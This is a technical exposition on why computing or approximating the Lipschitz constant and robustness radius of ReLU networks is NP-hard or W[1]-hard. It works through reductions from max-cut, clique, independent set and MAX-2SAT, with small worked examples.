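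### From a quadratic on a cube to a network

The same paper proves that no fast algorithm always finds L, unless P = NP. Its decision problem, LIP-CST, takes two matrices W1 and W2 and a number ℓ, and asks whether the l2 Lipschitz constant of

f(x) = W2 · max(0, W1 x)

is at most ℓ. There are no biases. Since the question asks for "at most", a steep region is a short proof of the answer "no", but a fast algorithm for either version of the question would settle the other one too.

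The reduction starts from the problem of maximising a quadratic function q(σ) = σᵀHσ over the cube in which every σ_k lies between 0 and 1. The matrix H is positive definite, meaning that q is positive at every σ other than zero. If all coordinates but one stay fixed, q is a convex function of the remaining one, so it is largest when that coordinate is 0 or 1. Moving each coordinate in turn to whichever of these values gives the larger q never lowers q, so q reaches its maximum at some corner of the cube. With n coordinates there are 2ⁿ corners, and *Computational complexity of norm-maximization* (1990) proves that finding the best one is NP-hard.

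To turn q into a network, write H as a sum of matrices h_i h_iᵀ. Then q(σ) = Σ (h_i · σ)². Let the vectors h_i be the columns of W1, so that the network has one input for each h_i and one hidden unit for each coordinate of σ. Let W2 be a row of ones. If σ records which units are on, the slope is

W2 · diag(σ) · W1 = (h_1 · σ, h_2 · σ, …),

and its squared l2 norm is q(σ). (The paper's appendix calls this sum the spectral norm. It is the square of that norm, which does not affect the argument.)

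Every corner σ corresponds to a pattern that some input produces. H equals W1 W1ᵀ and has full rank, so the rows of W1 are linearly independent and W1 x can take any value. For any pattern, some input x therefore makes W1 x equal to 1 for the units that should be on and −1 for the rest. This means L² is the maximum of q over the corners, which is also its maximum over the whole cube, so a fast algorithm for LIP-CST would solve the quadratic problem.

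A case with two units shows the two matrices at work. Let h_1 = (1, −1) and h_2 = (1, 0). Placed side by side as columns, they give W1 the rows (1, 1) and (−1, 0), so the network is

f(x) = max(0, x_1 + x_2) + max(0, −x_1).

With only the first unit on, σ = (1, 0) and q = 1² + 1² = 2. With only the second on, q = 1. With both on, q = 0² + 1² = 1. The largest q is 2, so L = √2. Turning on the second unit as well as the first reduces the network's steepness from √2 to 1.

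The entry of H for units i and j is the inner product w_i · w_j of their weight vectors, which are the rows of W1. It is −1 in the example because the two vectors point in partly opposite directions. If no inner product were negative, the steepest pattern would have every unit on. The 1990 paper likewise gives an efficient algorithm for the Euclidean norm on rectangular boxes, whose edge vectors are at right angles. The problem becomes hard when many pairs of units have negative inner products, because turning one unit off changes which others should stay on.

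### Slopes as points of a zonotope

The reduction uses networks of the form

f(x) = Σ max(0, w_i · x),

in which all output weights are 1. Any positive output weight can become 1 without changing the function, because a · max(0, w · x) equals max(0, aw · x) for a > 0. On each region, the slope is the sum of the w_i whose units are on. Finding L therefore looks like choosing the subset of the w_i with the longest sum.

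These sums have a geometric description. The zonotope generated by the w_i is the set Z of all points Σ λ_i w_i with every λ_i between 0 and 1. The expression max(0, w_i · x) is the largest value of λ_i w_i · x for such a λ_i, so f(x) is the largest value of z · x over all points z in Z. In other words, the slope at x is the point of Z that lies farthest in the direction of x. Such points are the corners, or vertices, of Z, and each linear region of f corresponds to one vertex. Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, derive from this correspondence that

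L = the largest dual norm of any point in Z.

Some subsets of the w_i may belong to no region, so one might worry that the longest sum is one of those. Under l2 this cannot happen. Let S be a subset whose sum g is as long as possible, and use g itself as the input. Suppose that a unit i in S were not on at this input, so that w_i · g ≤ 0. Removing w_i from the sum would change its squared length to

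‖g − w_i‖² = ‖g‖² − 2 w_i · g + ‖w_i‖²,

which is larger than ‖g‖² unless w_i is zero. But S already has the longest sum. In the same way, if a unit outside S had w_i · g ≥ 0, adding w_i would make the sum longer. So at x = g exactly the units in S are on. The full-rank condition in Scaman and Virmaux's proof is therefore not essential, since the pattern that matters occurs whatever the rank of H.

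For other norms, the argument uses an input u of length 1 for which u · g = ‖g‖, where g is the slope and ‖g‖ is its dual norm. The argument is the same except that ties may occur under l1 and l-infinity, where a unit with w_i · u = 0 can be in the subset or out of it without changing the norm. Some subsets with the largest norm may then match no input, but at least one always does. For example, take l1 inputs and the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The sum of all three is (1, 0), which has the largest possible dual norm, 1. No input turns on all three units, because the last two are never on together, but the input (1, 0) turns on only the first unit, which gives the same sum.

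As an example, take the vectors w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (0, 1) and w_3 = (−1, 1), which give the network

f(x) = max(0, x_1) + max(0, x_2) + max(0, x_2 − x_1).

The last three columns of the table give the dual norm of each slope.

| Units on | Slope | An input with this pattern | l2 inputs | l1 inputs | l-infinity inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | (−1, −2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
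| 2 | (0, 1) | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (−2, −1) | √2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 2 | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | √2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 3 | (0, 1) | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 3 | (−1, 2) | (−1, 2) | √5 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The best subset is {2, 3}, with slope (−1, 2), so L is √5 for l2 inputs, 2 for l1 inputs and 3 for l-infinity inputs. As expected from the argument, the input (−1, 2) produces this same subset. f is 5 at that input and 0 at the origin, and the distance between them is √5, so the ratio is √5. The zonotope is a hexagon whose vertices are the six slopes that occur. The two subsets that no input produces both sum to (0, 1), the hexagon's centre.

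The l2 product bound for this network is 3, because W1 and the row of ones each have operator norm √3. W1 stretches distances by √3 only along (1, −1), and a step in that direction changes the arguments of the three units in the proportions 1, −1 and −2. The output row reaches its full norm only when all three change equally. The exact value, √5 or about 2.24, accounts for this mismatch, but finding it meant checking every subset.

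Biases do not change the global constant L of such a network. Far from the origin they are negligible, so every pattern of the bias-free network still occurs. Biases can create additional regions, but the slopes there are also sums of some of the w_i, and no such sum has length greater than L. The local constant can be smaller than L, since a small ball may miss the steepest region, but it isn't easier to compute in general. Without biases, scaling an input by a positive number does not change its pattern, so every region extends to the origin, and the local constant on any ball around the origin equals L.

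### A graph whose largest cut is L²

The quadratic problem includes finding a graph's largest cut, the split of its nodes into two groups with the most edges between them. In the corresponding network, each edge of the graph has a direction and a network input that represents the flow along it. Each hidden unit stands for a node and receives the flow into the node minus the flow out of it. The network's output is the sum of all the positive net flows.

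Let S be the set of nodes whose units are on. An edge with both ends in S adds 1 to the slope at one end and subtracts 1 at the other, so it contributes nothing. An edge with neither end in S does not contribute either. Only an edge between S and the remaining nodes leaves an entry of 1 or −1. The slope therefore has one nonzero entry for each edge that the split cuts, and its l2 norm is the square root of their number. Since the longest sum always occurs at some input,

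L² = the size of the largest cut.

For a triangle with flows a, b and c around it, the network is

f = max(0, c − a) + max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − c).

In a triangle, any split with nodes on both sides cuts two edges, so L = √2. But finding a graph's largest cut is NP-hard in general, and therefore so is computing L.

For l-infinity inputs, the dual norm is l1, so L is the size of the largest cut. For lp inputs with p above 1, L is a fixed power of that size, so computing it is still NP-hard. The construction fails only at p = 1, where the dual norm is the largest absolute entry of the slope, which is 1 for every graph with at least one edge. L for l1 inputs is easy to compute for any network with only positive output weights, so a hardness proof for l1 inputs needs output weights of both signs.

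### Output weights of both signs

With negative output weights, f becomes a difference

f(x) = Σ max(0, w_i · x) − Σ max(0, v_j · x),

and each sum has its own zonotope. The slope at x is the farthest point of one zonotope in the direction of x minus the farthest point of the other in the same direction. The two points must belong to the same x, so one can't choose them separately to make their difference as long as possible.

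The argument that the longest sum always occurs breaks down at the negative units. Such a unit adds −v_j to the slope. In a sum g that is as long as possible, the negative units that take part are those with v_j · g < 0, because subtracting v_j then lengthens g. But at x = g, exactly those units are off. Some other input may still produce the pattern, but there may be none. In

max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x,

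both units together would give a slope of 2, yet they are never on at the same time and L = 1. The error can have no finite ratio at all. The function max(0, x) − max(0, x) is zero everywhere, so L = 0, while the first unit alone would give a slope of 1.

With a hidden layer, biases can also affect the Lipschitz constant L. For example, max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) has slope 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and is flat elsewhere, so L = 1. Without the bias, the function is zero everywhere, so L = 0.

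For networks with mixed signs, the largest norm over all patterns is thus only an upper bound on L. This bound is safe to use in a certificate, but computing it is also NP-hard because it equals L when all the signs are positive. Scaman and Virmaux's SeqLip algorithm applies this relaxation to a deep network one activation layer at a time.

### Every norm at once

Froese and colleagues, in their paper on zonotope containment, prove that computing L exactly for 2-layer networks is NP-hard for every p in (0, ∞], including p = 1. (For p below 1, the lp formula does not satisfy the triangle inequality, but the ratio that defines L still makes sense, with l-infinity in place of the dual norm.) Their proof assumes the algorithm is given the result of comparing a slope's norm with a threshold, so the hardness comes from choosing the region, not from calculating with roots.

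They reuse their network for finding k mutually connected nodes in a graph, one of each of k colours. Each colour c has one input x_c, and each node has its own positive integer. A function of x_c is zero except for narrow spikes of height 1 at the integers of the nodes with that colour. A spike at the integer m takes three ReLUs:

8 max(0, x − m + 1/8) − 16 max(0, x − m) + 8 max(0, x − m − 1/8).

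This function rises with slope 8, falls with slope −8 and is flat elsewhere. The negative middle term makes it return to zero. For each pair of colours, a function of the sum of their two inputs has one spike, with slopes 4 and −4, for each edge between nodes of those colours. The integers come from a Sidon set, in which all sums of two members differ, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, so the sum identifies the edge.

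There are T = k + k(k − 1)/2 of these functions, one for each colour and one for each pair of colours. They are all positive at the same input only if that input encodes k mutually connected nodes.

Froese and colleagues convert this into a statement about slopes by adding one more input y and replacing every x_c with x_c + Ty. On the side of a spike, a colour's function then changes with y at a rate of 8T. A pair's function does too, because its slope is 4 and y enters through both colours. If the k nodes exist, setting y = 0 and each x_c to 1/16 below the integer of its node places all T functions on the rising side of a spike. The slope in the direction of y is then T · 8T = 8T². One unit of y has length 1 in every lp norm, so L is at least 8T² for every p.

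If the nodes don't exist, at least one of the T functions is flat in every region. Each of the others contributes a slope vector whose dual norm is at most 8(T + 1), whatever the norm, so that

L ≤ (T − 1) · 8(T + 1) = 8T² − 8.

The factor T on y makes this bound work for all norms at once. It gives the entry for y so much weight that differences in how the norms combine the other entries cannot close the gap. An algorithm that decides whether L reaches 8T² can therefore be used to decide whether the k nodes exist.

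The gap is very narrow in relative terms. For k = 10, T is 55, and L is either at least 24,200 or at most 24,192. An error of 0.1% in estimating L would be larger than this gap, so this proof rules out fast exact computation but not a close approximation.

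## Why the Lipschitz constant of deeper networks cannot be approximated efficiently

With one hidden layer, the clique construction gives a gap only between Lipschitz constants of 24,200 and 24,192. A second hidden layer allows much wider gaps because its neurons can stay off and add nothing to the slope until many inputs take the right values at once. Jordan and Dimakis used this in 2020 to build networks whose Lipschitz constant equals the size of a graph's largest independent set, which is extremely hard to approximate. Later work rules out efficient approximation within any ratio for networks with at least three layers.

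An independent set is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. A single vertex is an independent set, and in a graph with n vertices, the largest independent set is at most n times as big. Efficient algorithms can't guarantee a much better approximation than this unless P = NP. David Zuckerman proved in *Linear Degree Extractors and the Inapproximability of Max Clique and Chromatic Number* (2007) that approximating the size of the largest independent set within a factor of n^(1−δ) is NP-hard for every fixed δ > 0.

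### One neuron for each vertex

The network of Jordan and Dimakis has one input x_i for each vertex i. A value near 1 labels the vertex as a member of the set, and a value near −1 labels it as a non-member. The first hidden layer clips each input with

ψ(x) = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x − 1) − 1,

which equals x between −1 and 1, stays at −1 below that range and stays at 1 above it.

The second hidden layer has one neuron for each vertex. Let d(i) be the number of neighbours of vertex i. The neuron's argument is

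I_i(x) = ψ(x_i) − Σ ψ(x_j) − (d(i) + 1 − ε),

where the sum runs over the neighbours j of i, and ε is a small positive number (the paper uses 1/(n + 2)). The output is

h(x) = Σ max(0, I_i(x)) / (d(i) + 1),

summed over all vertices. The network has three layers and 3n ReLUs, two for each ψ and one for each vertex.

The neurons that are on in the second layer always form an independent set. I_i contains the term ψ(x_i) and a term −ψ(x_j) for each neighbour j. Each of these d(i) + 1 terms is at most 1, and the neuron turns on only if their sum is within ε of its maximum, so every term must be above 1 − ε. Hence x_i > 1 − ε, and x_j < −1 + ε for every neighbour j. Two adjacent vertices can't both meet this condition, because the same input would have to be near both 1 and −1.

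The contributions of different neurons to one entry of the gradient never cancel, because they all have the same sign. If x_i is near 1, it can help turn on only its own neuron, and the output rises with x_i. If x_i is near −1, it can affect only its neighbours' neurons, and each of those falls as x_i rises. If x_i is in between, it affects no neuron that is on.

Finally, the l1 norm of the gradient is at most the number of neurons that are on. Each argument I_i has slope 1 or −1 in at most d(i) + 1 inputs, so its gradient has l1 norm at most d(i) + 1. The output weight 1/(d(i) + 1) reduces this to at most 1 per neuron. For every independent set S, the gradient has l1 norm |S| at the input where x_i is 1 − ε/(2n) for the vertices in S and −1 + ε/(2n) for the others. Each neuron in S is on at this input because its argument is at most ε/2 below its maximum. No x_i is in the flat part of ψ,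 so each of these neurons contributes exactly 1, and the contributions add up to |S| because none of them cancel.

For l-infinity inputs, the dual norm is l1, and therefore

L = the size of the largest independent set.

Take the path a–b–c, in which b is a neighbour of both a and c. The largest independent set is {a, c}. With ε = 0.2, the network is

h = max(0, I_a)/2 + max(0, I_b)/3 + max(0, I_c)/2,

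and for inputs between −1 and 1 the three arguments are

- I_a = x_a − x_b − 1.8
- I_b = x_b − x_a − x_c − 2.8
- I_c = x_c − x_b − 1.8

| Input (x_a, x_b, x_c) | Second-layer neurons on | Gradient | l1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (0.95, 0.95, −0.95) | none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (0.95, −0.95, −0.95) | a | (1/2, −1/2, 0) | 1 |
| (−0.95, 0.95, −0.95) | b | (−1/3, 1/3, −1/3) | 1 |
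| (0.95, −0.95, 0.95) | a and c | (1/2, −1, 1/2) | 2 |

The second row labels both a and b as members, although they are adjacent, and no neuron turns on. In the last row, the neurons of a and c each contribute a slope of −1/2 in x_b, for a total of −1. Moving from this input to (1, −1, 1) changes each coordinate by 0.05 and raises h from 0.1 to 0.2, a ratio of 2.

The steep region is small even on this graph. In the cube where every coordinate is between −1 and 1, only one point in 3,000 turns on both a and c, so if we computed gradients at a thousand random points, all of them would fall outside the region about seven times in ten.

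The problem is just as hard when restricted to inputs near a single point. All the steep regions lie within l-infinity distance 1 of the origin, so the local constant on that ball equals L. The hardness also does not come from the wrong gradients that can occur at the borders between regions in networks built by hand. Whatever value between 0 and 1 a program uses for the derivative of a ReLU at zero, each second-layer neuron still contributes at most 1, and the neurons that contribute form an independent set.

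### Other norms

When inputs are measured in the l1 norm, the dual norm is the largest absolute entry of the gradient, which in the network above doesn't give the number of vertices in the set. If the graph has no edges, for example, each neuron has its own input and an output weight of 1, so the largest entry is 1 regardless of how many vertices the graph has.

Jordan and Dimakis therefore add an input u that all the neurons share. The argument becomes

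I_i = ψ(x_i) − Σ ψ(x_j) + (d(i) + 1) ψ(u) − 2(d(i) + 1 − ε),

and the output weight becomes 1/(2(d(i) + 1)). A neuron now turns on only if u is also near 1. Each neuron that is on then adds

(d(i) + 1) / (2(d(i) + 1)) = 1/2

to the slope in u, so the entry for u is half the number of neurons that are on. No other entry can be larger. A vertex in the set affects only its own neuron, with a slope of at most 1/2, and a vertex outside it gets at most 1/4 from each neighbour in the set. So L is half the size of the largest independent set. On the path, the steepest gradient is (1/4, −1/2, 1/4, 1), with u last, and L = 1.

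The paper states its theorem only for l1 and l-infinity inputs, but the network with u also settles the norms in between. Each neuron that is on adds at most 1 to the l1 norm of the gradient. Every dual norm of a vector lies between its largest absolute entry and its l1 norm. If the largest independent set has size s, then

s/2 ≤ L ≤ s

for every lp norm with p ≥ 1. An algorithm that approximates L within a ratio α therefore approximates s within 2α, and a factor of 2 makes no difference to a bound of n^(1−δ).

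### The assumption and the exponent

Jordan and Dimakis (2020) proved that, under the ETH, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates L within a ratio of order d^(1−δ), for any constant δ > 0. Their proof needs only the weaker assumption P ≠ NP, because it combines Zuckerman's NP-hardness theorem with a polynomial-time reduction. Froese and colleagues, in their paper on zonotope containment, also describe the result as NP-hardness.

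A more serious problem is that d has two definitions. In the theorem, it is the number of inputs, but the preceding text defines it as the network's encoding size, meaning the length of its full description. These can differ greatly. For example, a graph with 1,000 vertices and an edge between half of all pairs gives a network with 1,000 inputs and 3,000 ReLUs, but about a million weights.

The graphs that make independent sets hard to approximate must have many edges. Suppose a graph has n vertices, with D neighbours each on average. A greedy algorithm repeatedly picks a vertex with the fewest neighbours and deletes it and its neighbours. The picked vertices always form an independent set of size at least n/(D + 1). No independent set has more than n vertices, so the algorithm achieves an approximation ratio of D + 1. If no efficient algorithm can achieve a ratio of n^(1−δ), then D must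 be about n^(1−δ) or more, which means nearly n² edges when δ is small.

The network has at least n(D + 1) weights, because I_i has a term for vertex i and one for each neighbour. Let N be the encoding size, which is at least the number of weights. Since D + 1 is at most n,

D + 1 ≤ √(n(D + 1)) ≤ √N.

On these networks, then, the greedy algorithm always approximates L within √N. The construction therefore cannot show that approximating L within N^0.9, for example, is hard, although the paper claims this. The error is that the proof compares the encoding lengths of the graph and the network, whereas Zuckerman's theorem is stated in terms of the number of vertices. The exponent 1 − δ is correct if the ratio is expressed in terms of the number of inputs or the number of ReLUs, which is only three times as large.

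### A network that may be constant

For l-infinity inputs, the Lipschitz constant L of the network h is always between 1 and n, so an algorithm that returns n without reading the weights achieves an approximation ratio of n. A different network can be used to prove that no efficient algorithm achieves this ratio or any other for deeper networks in general.

The new network starts from

f(x) = Σ w_ij |x_i − x_j|,

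which has one hidden layer and integer weights w_ij on the edges of a graph. As discussed in connection with the robustness radius, f is positive somewhere exactly when some cut of the graph has positive weight, which is NP-complete to decide.

Froese and colleagues, in their paper on injectivity and verification, prove the NP-completeness by a reduction from the densest-cut problem. Given a graph and a fraction a/b, the question is whether one can split the vertices into two groups so that edges join more than a/b of the pairs with one vertex in each group. Give every edge the weight b − a and every pair without an edge the weight −a. (The paper multiplies both weights by b, which changes nothing.) If a split separates s pairs, of which e are edges, its weight is

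(b − a)e − a(s − e) = be − as.

This is positive exactly when e/s > a/b.

Now pass the output through one more ReLU:

g(x) = max(0, f(x)).

This is a 3-layer network. If no cut has positive weight, g is zero everywhere and L = 0. Otherwise g is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, so L > 0. An algorithm with an approximation ratio α returns a number between L and αL, so it returns zero exactly when L is zero and therefore decides whether a positive cut exists. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the Lipschitz constant of 3-layer networks within any ratio, even one that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

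Froese and colleagues state this consequence for every lp norm and all greater depths. Extra depth makes no difference because g is never negative, so further ReLUs leave it unchanged.

A graph with three vertices and one edge, between 1 and 2, shows how suddenly L can change. Edges can join at most half of the pairs that a split separates. If the question is whether some split exceeds 1/2, the weights are 1 for the edge and −1 for the two other pairs, so

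f(x) = |x_1 − x_2| − |x_1 − x_3| − |x_2 − x_3|.

By the triangle inequality, this is never positive, so g is constant and L = 0. If the question is whether some split exceeds 1/3, the edge has weight 2, and the answer is yes. Where x_1 > x_2 > x_3, the function is now

f(x) = x_1 − 3x_2 + 2x_3,

which is positive at (3, 1, 0.5), for example. For l-infinity inputs, this slope has dual norm 1 + 3 + 2 = 6, and no other region where f is positive is steeper. So L = 6.

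If the edge has any weight w between 1 and 2, the same calculation gives L = 2w + 2, which is above 4. At w = 1, however, L is zero, so a rounding error in a single weight can turn a constant function into one with a slope above 4.

Froese and colleagues also use g to show that it is coNP-hard to recognise whether a given network of three or more layers computes a particular function, whichever function that is. A problem is coNP-hard if its "no" answers are as hard to find as the "yes" answers of an NP-hard problem. The proof adds g to a 3-layer network that computes the function. The sum still computes that function if and only if g is zero everywhere.

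### Does the hardness depend on L being zero?

One could object that a constant network is useless as a classifier and that a ratio is too strict a measure of error when L is zero. An algorithm that returned 10⁻⁹ for a constant network would be accurate enough in practice, but its approximation ratio would be infinite. The independent-set networks avoid this objection because L is at least 1/2 in all of them, but the hardness result for them rules out ratios only up to n^(1−δ).

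A small, known slope removes the zero and keeps the gap as large as one likes. Add an input t that appears nowhere in f, choose a large number R, and let

G(x, t) = max(0, f(x)) + t/R.

The network carries t through each hidden layer as max(0, t) − max(0, −t), which takes two ReLUs per layer.

If no cut has positive weight, G is t/R and L = 1/R in every lp norm. If some cut has positive weight, f is at least 1 at the corresponding 0/1 point. With t = 0, the output then rises from 0 to at least 1 over an l-infinity distance of 1, so L ≥ 1. The values of L in the two cases differ by a factor of at least R, and deciding which case holds is NP-hard.

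As with the robustness radius, other lp norms reduce the gap by a factor of at most n^(1/p), where n is the number of vertices. For a network with N ReLUs, R can be 2^N or larger. It is therefore NP-hard to approximate the Lipschitz constant of networks that are nowhere constant, even within a ratio that grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

The tiny coefficient 1/R is not essential either if the network can be deeper. Leave the slope in t at 1 and send max(0, f(x)) through k further hidden layers, each of which doubles its argument. The result is

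2^k max(0, f(x)) + t.

For l-infinity inputs, L is 1 if no cut has positive weight and at least 2^k otherwise. The added layers use only weights of 1, −1 and 2. Adding 20 such layers gives a gap of more than a million.

Allowing a fixed absolute error would not make the problem easier. Suppose an algorithm always came within 1 of the true L. For 10 · max(0, f(x)) with l-infinity inputs, L is either 0 or at least 10, so the algorithm would return at most 1 in the first case and at least 9 in the second. It would therefore again decide whether a positive cut exists.

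Local constants don't help with g either. Because g has no biases, its local constant on any ball around the origin equals L. Shifting g's input makes the same true around any other point.

### Why the proof needs a second hidden layer

For networks with one hidden layer, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether the Lipschitz constant L is zero. Froese and colleagues gave such a test for networks without biases and later noted that it also works with biases. A ReLU max(0, w · x + b) changes slope only on the hyperplane w · x + b = 0. The test groups the ReLUs that share a hyperplane and checks whether their changes in slope cancel. If they cancel on every hyperplane, the network is affine, so L is zero exactly when the slope at any one input is zero.

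The same idea gives an approximation of L with a guaranteed ratio. Choose any input that lies on none of the hyperplanes, and let v be the slope there. For each hyperplane k, let J_k be the total change in slope when the input crosses it. Compute

U = ‖v‖ + Σ ‖J_k‖

in the dual norm. To get from v to the slope of any other region, one adds or subtracts some of the J_k, so no slope has a norm larger than U. Hence L ≤ U.

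U also cannot be far too large. The slopes on the two sides of hyperplane k differ by J_k, so at least one of them has norm ‖J_k‖/2 or more, which means that ‖J_k‖ ≤ 2L. A network with n ReLUs has at most n hyperplanes, and ‖v‖ ≤ L, so

L ≤ U ≤ (2n + 1)L.

For 1 − |x|, both ReLUs change slope at x = 0. The slope is 1 on the left and −1 on the right, so U = 1 + 2 = 3, while L = 1. With a thousand ReLUs, the guaranteed ratio is 2,001. This is too large to be of much practical use, but it is finite, and no such guarantee is possible for 3-layer networks unless P = NP.

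Unlike the Lipschitz constant, the robustness radius is hard to approximate within any ratio even for networks with a single hidden layer, by the construction with h(x) − 1 in the section on the radius. A network's decision changes where its output crosses zero, and it is already hard to determine whether a 2-layer network's output does so near the input. The Lipschitz constant of a 2-layer network depends instead on its slopes, which change on hyperplanes given by the weights. In g, the last ReLU changes slope where f crosses zero. The second hidden layer therefore makes the slope depend on whether a 2-layer network has a positive output anywhere, which is hard to determine.

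## When few inputs, few layers or convexity make the problem easier

Most of the hard networks described so far have one input for every set, vertex or edge of the problem they encode. If a network has only a few inputs and a few layers, an algorithm can list all its linear regions and compute the Lipschitz constant L and the robustness radius r0 from them.

### Listing the regions

Each ReLU in the first hidden layer turns on or off at a hyperplane, which is a line if the network has two inputs. The lines from 100 ReLUs cut the plane into at most 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 pieces, so at most 5,051 of the 2^100 conceivable activation patterns occur inside a piece. In d dimensions, n hyperplanes produce O(n^d) pieces.

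Inside one of these pieces, the arguments of the second-layer ReLUs are affine functions of the input, so they cut the piece along at most n hyperplanes into O(n^d) parts. Each hidden layer multiplies the number of regions by at most O(n^d), so an l-layer network with n ReLUs per hidden layer has O(n^((l−1)d)) regions. In the September 2026 version of their paper on zonotope containment, Froese and colleagues give an algorithm that lists these regions layer by layer. It stores the inequalities and affine map of every region and uses linear programs to discard parts with no interior. The running time is n^((l−1)d) times a polynomial in the length of the network's description.

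L is then the largest dual norm among the stored slopes. The radius r0 is the smallest distance from the input to a point, in any region, where another class's score equals the predicted class's score. Scores are affine within each region, so finding the nearest such point in a region is a linear program for the l1 and l-infinity norms and a convex quadratic program for l2. L and r0 can therefore be computed in polynomial time when d and l are constants.

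Even for a small network with three inputs, three layers and 100 ReLUs per layer, n^((l−1)d) is 10^12. The method is useless for 784-pixel images, because a first layer with no more ReLUs than inputs can usually produce all 2ⁿ activation patterns.

### Why the number of inputs stays in the exponent

A better algorithm would keep d out of the exponent of n. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in d if some algorithm solves it in time f(d) times a fixed power of the input size, where f may grow arbitrarily fast. For n = 1,000 and d = 10, n^d is 10^30, whereas 2^d · n² is about 10^9.

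Researchers believe that no such algorithm exists for W[1]-hard problems. The standard example is finding k mutually connected nodes in a graph with n nodes. Trying all sets of k nodes takes about n^k steps, and under the ETH no algorithm can do it in f(k) · n^o(k) steps for any function f. To prove the same hardness for networks, a reduction must keep the number of inputs small whenever k is small. The set-cover reduction doesn't, because it creates an input for every set. A network with few inputs therefore corresponds to an instance with few sets, which is easy.

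The network that searches for k connected nodes, one of each of k colours, has only one input per colour. It was used earlier to show that L is hard to compute exactly with one hidden layer. Suppose the red nodes are numbered 1 and 2, the blue nodes are numbered 4 and 8, and the only edge joins 2 and 4. The red function has spikes at 1 and 2, the blue function has spikes at 4 and 8, and the function for the pair has one spike, where the inputs sum to 6. At (2, 4) all three functions equal 1, so the output is 3. At (1, 8) the output is 2, because no edge joins nodes whose numbers sum to 9.

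Inputs between the integers don't help. If both colour functions are positive, each input lies within 1/8 of a node's integer, so their sum lies within 1/4 of the sum of those integers. The pair function is positive there only if the two nodes share an edge. A larger graph makes the network wider but doesn't add inputs.

From this, Froese and colleagues deduce that deciding whether a 2-layer network has a positive output anywhere is W[1]-hard in d. Computing L exactly is also W[1]-hard, with k + 1 inputs. Under the ETH, neither problem can be solved in f(d) · N^o(d) steps, where N is the length of the network's description. Listing the regions is therefore close to optimal for any constant depth. The bound allows a smaller constant in the exponent, such as n^(d/2) instead of n^d, but not an exponent that grows more slowly than d.

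The robustness radius inherits the hardness, and in a stronger form. Froese and colleagues first shift the output so that its maximum is 1 if the k nodes exist and at most 0 otherwise. They then remove the biases by adding an input y, multiplying the first-layer biases by y and the output bias by |y|. The absolute value takes two more ReLUs in the same layer. The resulting function h is positive somewhere exactly when the k nodes exist, and it is zero wherever y = 0. Now consider the classifier

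h(x, y) + max(0, x_1)/R − 1

at the origin, built like the one-hidden-layer classifier in the section on the radius. If the nodes don't exist, h never helps, and the nearest decision boundary is at x_1 = R. If they do exist, h equals 1 at their integers with y = 1. These integers are at most of order |V|³, where |V| is the number of nodes in the graph, so under l-infinity r0 is at most of that order too. R is free, which means that approximating r0 within any ratio is W[1]-hard in d, even with one hidden layer.

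More layers make the problem harder. With three or more layers, any approximation of L is W[1]-hard in d, because of the same final ReLU that makes it NP-hard. Above W[1] are the classes W[2], W[3] and so on, each of which researchers believe to be harder than the last. Their standard problems are to decide whether a formula with several alternating levels of "and" and "or" can be made true by setting exactly k of its variables to true.

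A network with k inputs can test whether making k chosen variables true satisfies a Boolean formula. Each input holds the index of one true variable, and the first hidden layer has a spike for each possible index. Each later layer evaluates one level of the formula. An "or" of values between 0 and 1 is their sum, clipped at 1, and an "and" of m values is max(0, their sum − m + 1). Froese and colleagues use this construction to prove that deciding positivity and computing the Lipschitz constant L exactly are W[l−1]-hard for l-layer networks.

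### One input and many layers

The exponent (l − 1)d also contains the depth, and depth alone is enough to make L hard. With a single input, a network with one hidden layer of n ReLUs has at most n + 1 linear pieces, but each further layer can multiply the number of pieces. The usual example is the tent map,

g(x) = max(0, 2x) − 2 max(0, 2x − 1),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying it n times in a row gives a sawtooth T_n, which has 2ⁿ pieces between 0 and 1, each with slope 2ⁿ or −2ⁿ. The whole sawtooth takes only 2n ReLUs.

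Li, Liu and You (2026), in *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs*, use the sawtooth to encode MAX-2SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible from a list in which each clause has two terms. The paper is mainly about the quadratic programs that controllers solve repeatedly in industrial plants, and the network is an intermediate step.

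For n variables, they cut the interval from 0 to 1 into 2ⁿ equal parts, one for each assignment. Variable k gets the signal

b_k(x) = T_k(max(0, 2 T_{n−k}(x) − 1)).

On each part where the variable is true, this is a tent of height 1 whose sides have slope 2^(n+1) and −2^(n+1). On the other parts it is zero. A negated variable gets the same tent on the complementary parts. All signals that are not zero on a part coincide there, so the maximum of two signals acts as an "or". The network adds up these maxima over all clauses. On a part where q clauses hold, the sum is q copies of the same tent, and therefore, on the interval from 0 to 1,

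L = 2^(n+1) · (the largest number of clauses that one assignment satisfies).

For the clauses "u or v" and "not u or not v", the interval has four parts. From left to right, they stand for both variables false, only u true, both true, and only v true. These assignments satisfy 1, 2, 1, and 2 clauses, so the slopes have sizes 8, 16, 8, and 16, and L is 16.

Johan Håstad proved that approximating MAX-2SAT within a ratio below 22/21 is NP-hard. In a reduction by Li and colleagues, the Lipschitz constant L of a network with one input is a known multiple of the MAX-2SAT optimum, so approximating L within a ratio below 22/21 is also NP-hard. Since 22/21 is about 1.048, this leaves open whether an efficient algorithm could approximate L within 5%.

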